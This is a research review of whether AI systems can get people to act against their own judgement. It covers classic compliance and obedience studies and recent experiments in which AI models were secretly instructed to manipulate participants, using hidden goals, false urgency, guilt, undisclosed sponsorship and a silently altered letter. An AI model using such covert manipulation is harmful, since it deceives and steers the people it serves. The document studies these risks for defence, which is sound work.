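# How AI could get people to take harmful actions without changing their beliefs

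## What it means to act on a request without agreeing with it

People often do what someone asks of them while still thinking it wrong or unwise. For example, late on a Friday, a clerk in a company's accounts department gets a message from her manager telling her to send £40,000 to a supplier. She has never heard of the supplier, and there is no purchase order. She thinks the payment is wrong and writes back to say so. He answers that he will take responsibility, that the supplier is waiting, and that he would rather not have this conversation again. She sends the money. If a friend asked her that evening whether the payment was right, she would say no, just as she would have that morning.

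A clerk can make a payment because a message asks her to, without changing her mind about whether she should. An AI system could send that message, since such systems now write to people, ask them for things and follow up. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists influence and manipulation among the risks from malicious use of general-purpose AI. Research on that risk has mostly looked at what people believe after they talk to an AI. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier experiments measured changes in belief but not in behaviour. Measuring only beliefs would not detect a case like the clerk's, because her beliefs stayed the same.

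### The terms

Five things in her case are easy to confuse. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that there is no purchase order. An attitude is a standing evaluation, such as her disapproval of paying without paperwork. Her private judgement is what she thinks of this particular payment when nobody is pressing her, which is that it is wrong. Her intention is what she plans to do, and it can differ from her judgement. By the time she opens the banking page, she intends to pay. The action is the payment itself.

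Compliance means doing what someone asks or orders, whether or not one agrees. The clerk complied, and a colleague who thought the payment was fine would have been complying too. Someone who complies while still thinking she should not is acting against her judgement. The clerk is also a gatekeeper, a person who must approve an action before it takes effect, so her doubts mattered to other people as well.

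The terms for influence are less settled. In this report, persuasion means influencing a person by changing what they believe or value. Manipulation bypasses or undermines their reasoning, for example through guilt, false urgency or deception. Coercion threatens them with bad consequences if they refuse. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion more broadly, as any influence directed at a person's belief or behaviour. They treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion, and coercion as a separate category in which the person's options are forcibly narrowed. A paper's claim that an AI "persuaded" people may therefore refer only to a change in their actions, not in their beliefs.

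### Public compliance and private acceptance

Leon Festinger and Herbert Kelman, two American social psychologists, worked out the classic version of the distinction in the 1950s. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, put it this way: in compliance a person agrees with the group in public and keeps their own view, while in acceptance the group's view becomes their own. (This is a narrower sense of "compliance" than the one above, because it excludes people who agree.)

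The usual way to test whether people agree or are only going along is to let them answer in private. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same plainly wrong answer. Sowden and colleagues cite a version in which people followed the actors' wrong answers 43% of the time when they answered aloud and 12.5% of the time when they answered privately. People under no group pressure erred about 1% of the time. Most of the conformity therefore disappeared when others couldn't hear the answers, though some of it reflected real doubt about the lines. A second experiment found a smaller drop, from 58% to 33%.

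These comparisons may make acceptance look rarer than it is, because people who answered privately while everyone else spoke aloud may have felt like outsiders and resisted the group. Sowden and colleagues therefore had the same 21 women say some answers aloud and type others. The researchers found both compliance and acceptance in the same people, and more compliance with three actors than with two. All of these experiments asked people to judge lines or shades of grey, where a wrong answer harms nobody.

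In Kelman's first experiment, reported in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (1953), seventh-graders in New Haven listened to a talk that favoured jungle comics over the superhero comics most of them preferred, then wrote essays on which were better. Some classes were offered no reward for siding with the speaker. In others, five pupils per class could win cinema passes by doing so, and in the rest every pupil who did so would get one. The share who fully sided with the speaker rose with the certainty of the reward, from 32 of 76 with no reward to 49 of 72 with an uncertain one and 61 of 76 with a sure one. But attitudes, measured by questionnaires before and after the talk, changed most with the uncertain reward. The average shift towards the speaker was 0.73 points with no reward, 4.52 with an uncertain one and 2.56 with a sure one. The difference between the two rewarded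 groups is statistically weak, although it became stronger once Kelman adjusted for their different shares of conformers.

Kelman later divided private acceptance of influence into two kinds, identification and internalization. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006), which looks back on this work, distinguishes both from compliance. In compliance, a person accepts influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, the person accepts it to keep up a relationship that matters to their sense of self. In internalization, the person accepts it because the idea fits their own values. Each lasts under different conditions. To test this, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible,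 or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that only reminded them of him, and one with no link to him. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on his seeing the answers, while agreement with the credible speaker held up on all three questionnaires.

Compliance that depends on someone watching is a fragile basis for a habit. If the manager left the company, the clerk would probably go back to refusing unknown suppliers. But the pressure only has to last long enough for the clerk to make a bank transfer, which takes about a minute.

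People can also come to agree with an act after doing it. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave Stanford students an hour of deliberately dull work, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time, then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student it had been fun. Three of the 51 who got the offer refused. An interviewer who did not know who had received what then asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 to +5. Students who had told no lie averaged −0.45 and those paid $20 averaged a similar −0.05, but those paid $1 averaged +1.35. Festinger argued that $20 is reason enough to say something false, whereas a person who does it for $1 feels a mismatch and eases it by deciding the work was not so bad. Each group had only 20 people, and the opinion was trivial. Still, the result shows why "against one's judgement"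 has to refer to the person's judgement when they act. A week after making the payment, the clerk might be in favour of it, possibly because she had made it.

### How loosely attitudes and intentions govern action

None of this would be surprising if people's views had only a loose hold on what they do in general, and there is a long line of evidence that the hold is loose. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. Of 251 hotels, restaurants and camps, one refused them. Six months after each visit he wrote to ask whether the place would accept Chinese guests, and over 90% of those who replied said no. Frymier and Nadler (2017), in *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors*, list the holes in this: the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the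 desk, and the staff may have cared more about politeness, avoiding a fuss or taking the money. The second of these is less a hole than a finding. Saying no to three people standing in the lobby costs something that saying no by post does not. (In this instance people behaved better than their stated views.)

The psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies in 1969 and found that attitudes were more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related. A few correlations reached about 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but most were low. Later work softened this conclusion considerably, because much of the early research had compared a general attitude with one specific act. When Davidson and Jaccard followed 244 women for two years, as Frymier and Nadler recount, attitude towards birth control in general barely predicted who used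 the pill (0.083), while attitude towards using the pill in the next two years predicted it fairly well (0.572). Schuman and Johnson's 1976 review, *Attitudes and behavior*, concluded that attitudes matter, but that nobody should measure them as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

Correlations of this kind compare people who already differ, so they don't show whether changing someone's mind changes what they do. Festinger (1964) looked for studies of that question in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change* and found three. In the clearest, researchers gave mothers of babies a pamphlet arguing for starting toilet training at 24 months. The mothers' preferred starting age immediately rose by 2.3 months, and six months later it was still 1.6 months higher. But they started training only 1.2 months later than they had first said they would, while mothers who never saw the pamphlet started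 2.0 months later than they had said. Festinger detected no effect of the mothers' changed opinion on what they did. In another of the three studies, a two-week course convinced factory foremen that consideration for their workers was important, but their behaviour on the job showed no consistent difference. These studies were small, and the mothers reported their own behaviour. Festinger also remarked that behaviour depends on much besides private attitude, but he was discussing a different study, which found a fairly small link between students' existing attitudes to race and their willingness to be photographed with a Black person.

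The best modern figures are for intentions, which should be more closely tied to action than attitudes are. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened an intention. On average, the treated and untreated groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations in intention and by 0.36 in behaviour, roughly half as much. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group but scored higher on the behaviour than only about 64%.

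That result is mostly about people failing to do what they intend, which is not the clerk's problem. It shows that people's thoughts and intentions don't fully determine what they do, but it would take separate evidence to show that anyone can exploit this to get unwilling people to do harmful things.

### A model of the decision

A little arithmetic helps to keep the different routes to compliance apart. It is a device for exposition only: it comes from no published study, and nobody has tested it. Say that a person complies when

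r > w × d

Here d is how bad she judges the act to be, and w is how much that judgement affects her decision at that moment. r is everything she expects to lose by refusing, such as money, standing, comfort or safety. The units are arbitrary.

| Situation | w | d | r | w × d | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | Refuses |
| Persuasion lowers d | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Complies |
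| Pressure raises r | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Complies |
| Something lowers w | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | Complies |
| Six separate steps | 1 | 1 each | 2 each | 1 each | Complies six times |

At first the clerk refuses, because she rates the badness of the payment (d) at 6 and the consequences of saying no (r) at 4. Her manager might convince her that the supplier is an old partner with late paperwork, which lowers d to 3. Or he might hint that her contract is up for renewal, which raises r to 7 without changing how bad she thinks the payment is. He might instead tell her that the decision is his and she is only carrying it out, which leaves d unchanged but may lower w. Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks on an experimenter's orders, can be read this way.

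In the last row, the action is split into small steps. She adds the supplier to the system, then enters the account number, then raises the spending limit, and so on. At each step, refusing would be slightly more awkward than the step is bad. By the end she has done something she would have scored at 6 as a whole, although the awkwardness of refusing any one step was never more than 2. This works only if she judges each step by itself. If she sees at the first step where the rest are leading and scores the whole, d is 6 again and she stops.

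Someone who sees only that the money left the account cannot tell which row describes what happened. Finding out requires measuring d as well as the action, as a few experiments with AI and petitions have done. The contraception study suggests asking about the exact act rather than the general topic, and the peg-turning study suggests not waiting too long to ask.

The rows also need different defences. A safeguard on belief, such as training in spotting fake invoices, is meant to stop people being convinced of false or harmful things. It keeps d from falling when it shouldn't, but does little for a clerk whose d never changed. A safeguard on action blocks, delays, checks or reverses an action whatever the person taking it believes. For example, a bank can hold every first payment to a new supplier for two days without knowing what the clerk thought.

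The model is crude in at least two ways. It puts wrongness and cost on one scale, though some people will refuse to do certain things whatever the consequences. And w and d are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who says "it was bad, but it wasn't my decision" may judge the act as harshly as before but give that judgement little weight, or may now judge it less harshly.

### Central and borderline cases

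Pressure does change one belief, since the clerk who hears the hint about her contract now believes that refusing is dangerous. But her view of the payment stays the same, and in that sense people can act without a change of belief. If the hint is a bluff, she has a false belief about r, but she still thinks the payment is wrong, so the case remains a central one.

A bank teller who hands cash to an armed robber is harder to classify. She still thinks robbery is wrong, but she also thinks, correctly, that the threat means she should hand over the money, so she isn't strictly acting against her judgement. The clerk might be in the same position if she needs the job badly enough, or she might believe even as she clicks that she should refuse and take the consequences. Either way she complies without being persuaded, and the two cases look the same from outside.

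Lies about the facts are a borderline case. If the manager attaches a forged purchase order, the clerk pays because she believes something false, and d falls. Her values haven't changed, and she still thinks nobody should pay without paperwork. Akbulut and colleagues count deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Here it is closer to persuasion, because it works by changing what she believes about the act, and a phone call to the supplier could correct that belief.

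Hiding the purpose of a task is borderline for a different reason. Suppose the clerk only types an account number into a form, and nothing tells her that a payment will follow. She never had the chance to form a judgement about the payment, so she has not overridden one, and d has no value to compare with r. The six steps in the table become the same kind of case if she cannot see what they lead to. A gatekeeper who approves requests without reading them is in a similar position, except that the information was on the screen.

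## Experiments that measured both beliefs and actions after talking to an AI

A few experiments have recorded both what people thought and what they did after talking to an AI. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two of them, with 14,779 adults in the UK.

### Signing a petition after a chat

Participants rated their support for a real petition, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales. Each study used eight petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs, and the researchers randomly assigned one to each participant. Participants then had a text conversation with an AI model for about seven minutes. For about four in five participants, the researchers had instructed the model to get them to sign the petition without revealing this aim. The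 rest, the control group, talked to a model about a non-political topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

Afterwards, everyone rated the petition and the organisation again and then had the chance to sign. Signing required opening the petition page, typing in a name and email address, agreeing to receive updates and pressing the button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

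In the first study, which had 8,000 participants, people randomly assigned to the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than those who weren't (a difference called the treatment effect). They also gave the organisation 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They put slightly more effort into a tedious clicking task that earned money for the organisation, but that difference stops being statistically reliable if one of the eight petitions is left out. When they were later allowed to move the money they had raised to a different charity, they were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation.

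The second study, with 9,950 responses, found a larger effect on signing, of 19.7 points. On average, people's attitudes changed along with their actions. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18. If opinions follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.15 would move someone from the middle of the range to about the 56th percentile.

The second study also compared eight persuasion strategies. Seven each used one approach: facts about the issue, facts about what a single signature can achieve, emotion, the person's picture of themselves as someone who acts on their values, the regret they might feel later, a concrete plan for when and how to act, or a series of growing commitments. In the eighth, the AI could combine these freely. All eight increased signing, from 16.2 percentage points for facts about the issue to 23.7 for the combination. Concrete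 plans (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6) ranked second and third. Effects on attitudes varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and facts about the issue did well on that measure.

### How much the missing correlation can bear

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first study combined five AI models with three kinds of instruction, giving 15 versions of the persuasive conversation. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across those 15 versions and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second study. The researchers take this as a sign that changing minds and getting people to act may work through different mechanisms, and warn that findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

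The correlations are based on only 15 data points in the first study and 8 in the second. Their 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Fisher's transformation, are about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so the data are consistent with either a fairly strong positive relationship or a negative one. Each version in the first study also had only about 430 participants, so chance alone could shift its signing rate by up to about 5 percentage points in either direction. Such errors pull a correlation towards zero even when the true effects rise and fall together.

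Other results in the same data better support the idea of different mechanisms. In the first study, the versions that people said taught them more also raised support more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15). By the same calculation, the intervals for these correlations are about 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, which do not overlap. Facts about the issue, which did well on attitudes in the second study, did worst on signing. These results suggest that changing minds and collecting signatures require different approaches.

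The correlation doesn't show that people acted against their own views, because it compares versions of a conversation and doesn't measure whether the individuals who signed agreed with the petition. In further, exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effects on behaviour came mostly from people who had. This alone could produce a correlation near zero. For example, a conversation full of facts might persuade some doubters who still don't sign, while a conversation about when and how to sign might get existing supporters to sign. The two effects would then be largely unrelated, even though nobody had signed a petition they disagreed with.

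Political scientists call the second process mobilisation. In the previous section's model, a supporter of voting reform already had a d of about zero and only needed to be asked. The clerk's d was 6, so we can't learn much about her from an experiment in which most of the extra action comes from people who already approve of it.

The acts were also easy and harmless, as the researchers acknowledge. Signing takes a minute and an email address. They add that they were paying people to sit through the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives some evidence of how much that matters. In that experiment, 3,160 people used a chatbot over several weeks. For some of them, the chatbot had instructions to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks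 of this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation in a paid survey shifted them by 0.36. The covert version had so little effect mainly because the subject rarely came up. This is reassuring about chatbots that wait for a subject to come up, but less so about an AI agent that sends the first message and follows up. The experiment also measured only attitudes, not actions.

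### Giving money

A second team with several of the same members tested a somewhat more costly act, donating money. In the last of four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. A control group had a non-political chat before making the same decision. The AI, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised giving by 21.3p per person compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

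About four and a half months later, when the charity already had the money from the first donations, the researchers gave the same people a new donation decision. They detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on it.

People rated the AI's arguments as stronger than the canvassers', and said they learned more from the AI and found it more pleasant to talk to. The most likely interpretation is that many of them came to think giving was a good idea, and nothing in this result suggests that people gave reluctantly.

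### Policy, investments and supplements

The study by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, rated their view again, and then had two chances to act on it. The first was a commitment only in principle, for example to sign a petition or see an adviser. The second cost them some or all of a small bonus.

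Two of the three groups learned about the topic by talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. In one group, the model had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive, but it was not told to manipulate. In the other, it had the same kind of goal and was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics. The third group, the control, turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead. Because the cards could also persuade people, an effect of the AI was harder to detect.

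The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards, and "firmed up" those who began neutral or on the same side. An asterisk marks a statistically reliable difference from the cards.

| Domain | Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
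|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| | Firmed up | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| | Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| | Donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment | Changed sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| | Firmed up | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Invested the bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health | Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
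| | Firmed up | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| | Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Beliefs changed considerably more than actions. In the investment task, the AI nearly doubled the share of people who changed sides, but raised the share who put their own bonus into the plan by only 8 to 10 percentage points. In the health task, the manipulative AI changed some people's minds but had no detectable effect on what participants did. (The AI without manipulative instructions strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. Participants found the chatbot repetitive on health and not very knowledgeable, and the cards, which posed as reviews from other users, were unusually effective.) If AI systems were good at getting people to act without changing their beliefs, we would expect some experiment in this table to show actions changing more than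 beliefs.

But the design gave that pattern almost no chance to appear. The petition always matched the view the participant had just stated, so someone who ended up opposing live facial recognition saw a petition against it. Participants likewise invested in the plan they had drawn up themselves and bought the supplement they had said they preferred. The study therefore measured how far people will act on a view the AI has influenced, and could not have detected someone who, like the clerk, objects to an action and does it anyway.

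The model instructed to manipulate people got almost no more petition signatures or donations than the other model, although it clearly used far more manipulation. A separate AI model checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of responses from the other. These rates are approximate, because the checker was very accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

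Conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear were, if anything, followed by less belief change and less action. The researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and the model may have used guilt mostly when somebody was already resisting, so this result doesn't show that guilt is ineffective.

Beliefs and actions followed different patterns only when countries were compared. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK or the US to make commitments in the policy and health tasks, even though their views firmed up less. These figures combine all participants, including those who saw only the cards, so they probably reflect how people in different places respond to being asked rather than anything the AI did.

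### Purchases, book choices and a switched letter

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants imagined themselves in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. One of the harmful trackers had the marks of an online scam, and another had a low price but a hidden subscription fee. Participants rated all four options before and after talking to an AI for at least ten turns. Some talked to a neutral assistant, some to one with a hidden incentive to push a harmful option, and some to one with the same incentive and a list of psychological tactics.

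In the purchasing situations, about 60% of decisions made with either manipulative assistant shifted to a harmful option, compared with 28% with the neutral one (though the abstract gives 36%). In the emotional situations, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The list of tactics made no difference to how often people shifted, which fits the DeepMind result.

Sabour and colleagues recorded changes in ratings, which they describe as decisions, but nobody bought a tracker. Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful, and only a minority mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Participants had come to prefer the bad option, so this is evidence about persuasion, or about manipulation that works by changing what people think. It belongs in the row of the earlier table where d falls.

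A more recent experiment used a real choice and tried to check whether people had merely gone along with the AI. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book to keep. They had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot came with a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, 55.5% chose one, a drop that could be due to chance.

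Participants could then swap the book for $1. Those who had used the chatbot were no more likely to take the money than those who had used the search page. The researchers reasoned that they would have taken it readily if the chatbot had only produced superficial compliance. Next, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, compared with 1.2 in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that most of these choices reflected genuine interest.

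This check probably rules out widespread regret, but it isn't very sensitive. Between 60% and 70% of people in every group took the dollar, which suggests that few of them cared much about their book, however they had chosen it. There was also nothing wrong with picking a sponsored novel, and participants hadn't already judged that they shouldn't.

Only one of the newer studies found individuals whose action visibly contradicted what they said they wanted. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, put 360 people in the role of an investor who decides to pull out of a start-up and asks an AI assistant to write the cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and for 60 participants it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. 45 of them sent it. When asked afterwards what they wanted, 34 of the 45 said suspension and 11 said cancellation.

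Those 11 people may not have read the letter closely, even though they appear to have acted against their judgement. On average, the 60 people who got the switched letter found the assistant no pushier than those who got the correct letter did. If the 11 didn't notice the switch, they didn't override any objection, and they are closer to the clerk who types an account number into a form without knowing that a payment will follow.

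The results from the 60 people who got the correct letter are another reason for caution. Of these, 53 sent the cancellation, but 26 of the 60 said afterwards that they wanted a suspension, so at least 19 did both. Later answers contradicted the letter more often when the assistant had done exactly as it was told. Perhaps people changed their minds after sending it, or never held a firm view about an imaginary start-up. Either way, as Yang points out, a question asked after the act can't establish what someone understood when they acted.

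*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that manipulative framing by an AI affected the trust, compliance and decisions of 120 participants, and that framing that relied on authority had the strongest effect. That is a small group for comparing several kinds of framing, and compliance alone doesn't show whether people agreed.

### The missing test

None of these experiments reports how many people an AI causes to do something while they still think they shouldn't. Researchers could measure this with a simple experiment. They would recruit people who judge a particular act to be wrong, and record that judgement before any pressure starts. They would randomly assign half of them to an AI that presses them to do it, and the other half to an AI that mentions the option only once. Just before the moment of acting, they would ask everyone again, in private, whether they think the act is wrong, and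 then record who does it.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and all of them are opposed at the start. The numbers below are invented.

| | Pressed by the AI | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted while still opposed | 120 (12%) | 40 (4%) | 8 points |
| Acted after a change of mind | 60 (6%) | 10 (1%) | 5 points |
| Acted in total | 180 (18%) | 50 (5%) | 13 points |

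Researchers who recorded only actions would find an effect of 13 points and might well call it persuasion. Asking the second question as well shows that 8 of those points came from people acting against their judgement and 5 from people whose judgement had changed. With groups of this size, the margin of error on the 8 points would be about 2.4 either way, which is small enough for the result to be useful.

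Each percentage is a share of all 1,000 people in the group, including those who changed their minds and those who did nothing. Comparing only the people in each group who were still opposed at the end would give a biased result. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the AI then affects who is still opposed, so the people still opposed in one group are no longer comparable to those in the other.

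Comparing only the people who still think an action is wrong can make an AI appear to push people into acting against their judgement when it doesn't. In a hypothetical experiment, the treated and control groups each have 1,000 people who start out opposed to the action, and 40 in each group would do it anyway. The AI convinces 400 of the other 960 people in the treated group that the action is acceptable, and has no other effect. The 40 who act while opposed are then 6.7% of the 600 treated people who are still opposed, but 4% of the 1,000 in the control group, so the AI appears to have raised the rate by 2.7 points. As a share of everyone in each group, the rate is 4% in both, which correctly shows no effect. The bias can also run the other way, if the people who are easiest to convince are also the most likely to give in.

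The 8 points are a net figure even when calculated properly. The AI may persuade some people who would have acted against their judgement anyway, which moves them from the first row of the table to the second. The first row's difference would then be smaller than the share of people the AI led to act against their judgement.

Careless answers could also distort the result. Suppose one in ten of the people who act have changed their minds but tick "still wrong" by mistake. That would produce about 18 false cases among the 180 who act in one group and 5 among the 50 in the other, a spurious effect of 1.3 points. This wouldn't explain an effect of 8 points, but it could easily account for one of 1 or 2. Asking the question may also make people stop and think, which would reduce the behaviour being measured. Asking only a random half of each group would show the size of that reduction.

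A first attempt might not need new participants, because Hackenburg and colleagues have made the data from their petition experiments public. In those experiments, people rated the petition after the conversation and before they had the chance to sign it. Someone could take the people who opposed a petition at the outset and count how many signed it while still opposing it, with and without the persuasive conversation. There may not be many such people, and disagreeing with a petition is milder than thinking it wrong to sign.

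The harder constraint is ethical. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements in theirs. Sabour and colleagues used only hypothetical situations, screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, and explained the best choices to all participants at the end. Within these limits, the missing test could ask people to give their bonus to a campaign they object to and refund them afterwards, but it could not let them send a stranger's savings to a fraudster.

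An experiment also couldn't threaten anyone's job. Researchers can make participants lose 50p or have a slightly awkward conversation if they refuse, while the clerk could lose her contract. The act can be only slightly wrong and the penalty for refusing has to be small, so even a clear result would be a poor guide to how often people give in when the act is seriously wrong and the penalty is large. Researchers could instead fake a serious harm, as Milgram did with his electric shocks, but that means deceiving people about something that may distress them.

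## Obedience to authority, human and machine

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 put people in a position closer to the clerk's than any experiment with AI has so far. His participants had good reason to think that what they were doing was wrong, and many said so while they did it.

### Milgram's procedure

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) describes recruiting 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen and labourers. He told them the experiment was about memory and learning. Each man received $4.50 for turning up, which he could keep whatever happened next. At the laboratory he met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant posing as another volunteer. He and the accountant drew slips to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had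 "Teacher" written on them, so the accountant always became the learner.

The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. He said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage. The teacher then sat down at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The learner never received any shocks, but the experimenter gave the teacher a real one of 45 volts to make the machine convincing.

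The teacher read out pairs of words, tested the learner on them, and gave him a shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner got about three in four answers wrong. He did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and carry on.

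When a teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, which Milgram called prods, and used them in order. He began with "Please continue." If that failed, he said that the experiment required the teacher to continue, then that continuing was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended, and the experimenter had no way of punishing him.

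Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. The other 14 refused to go on between 300 and 375 volts. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result from a description, and on average they guessed that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts.

### What the distress shows

Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned and dug their fingernails into their skin. Fourteen laughed nervously, and one had such a violent fit of laughter that the session had to stop. An observer described a businessman who arrived smiling and confident and within 20 minutes was twitching and stuttering. At one point he muttered, "Oh God, let's stop it", but he obeyed to the end.

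Milgram concluded from the men's remarks and behaviour that they were often "acting against their own values". Many expressed deep disapproval of shocking a man who objected, and others called it stupid and senseless. These remarks are better evidence of this than the trembling, because people can tremble while doing something they think is right, as a student nurse might when giving a first injection. But Milgram didn't ask each man, just before the last switches, whether he thought he should go on, and some of the men stayed calm throughout. So the experiment shows that some of the men obeyed against their judgement, but not how many of the 26 did.

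### What changed the result

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 people and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets and analysed 21 of the versions together, in which 323 of 740 people (44%) continued to 450 volts. The table shows the standard version, in which the learner protested aloud from the next room, and the changes that made the most difference.

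| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 | 63% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 38% |
| Experimenter leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 | 23% |
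| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 3% |

(The figure for disagreeing experimenters comes from the second part of that session, because the first part ended at 150 volts.)

The last row gives the best evidence of what people wanted to do. When the experimenter left the level up to them, only 1 person in 40 chose the maximum. That version is a rough control group for the standard one, and the gap of 60 percentage points suggests that people went to 450 volts almost entirely because someone told them to. Nobody recorded what either group thought of the act, so the comparison isn't quite the missing test. Milgram also ran the versions one after another over ten months, not as a single randomised experiment.

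Obedience in Milgram's experiments fell when the victim was closer, when the experimenter was further away, and when somebody else in the room objected. These effects held up when Haslam and colleagues tested 14 features of the different versions together, but the effect of the setting's prestige did not. Milgram moved one version from Yale to a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 people obeyed, and textbooks often contrast this with the higher rate at Yale. But in two versions at Yale that differed only in the actors, 26 and 20 out of 40 people obeyed, so a drop to 19 is weak evidence that the setting mattered.

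### Did people believe in the shocks?

If a participant thought the shocks were fake, his obedience doesn't show that authority overrode his objections. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, the 40 men believed the shocks were real. When he asked them how painful the last shocks had been, on a scale that went up to 14, the average answer was 13.42. It is hard to know how reliable those answers are, because a man who had realized the shocks were fake might not have wanted to spoil the study, and one who had believed they were real might have preferred to say he hadn't.

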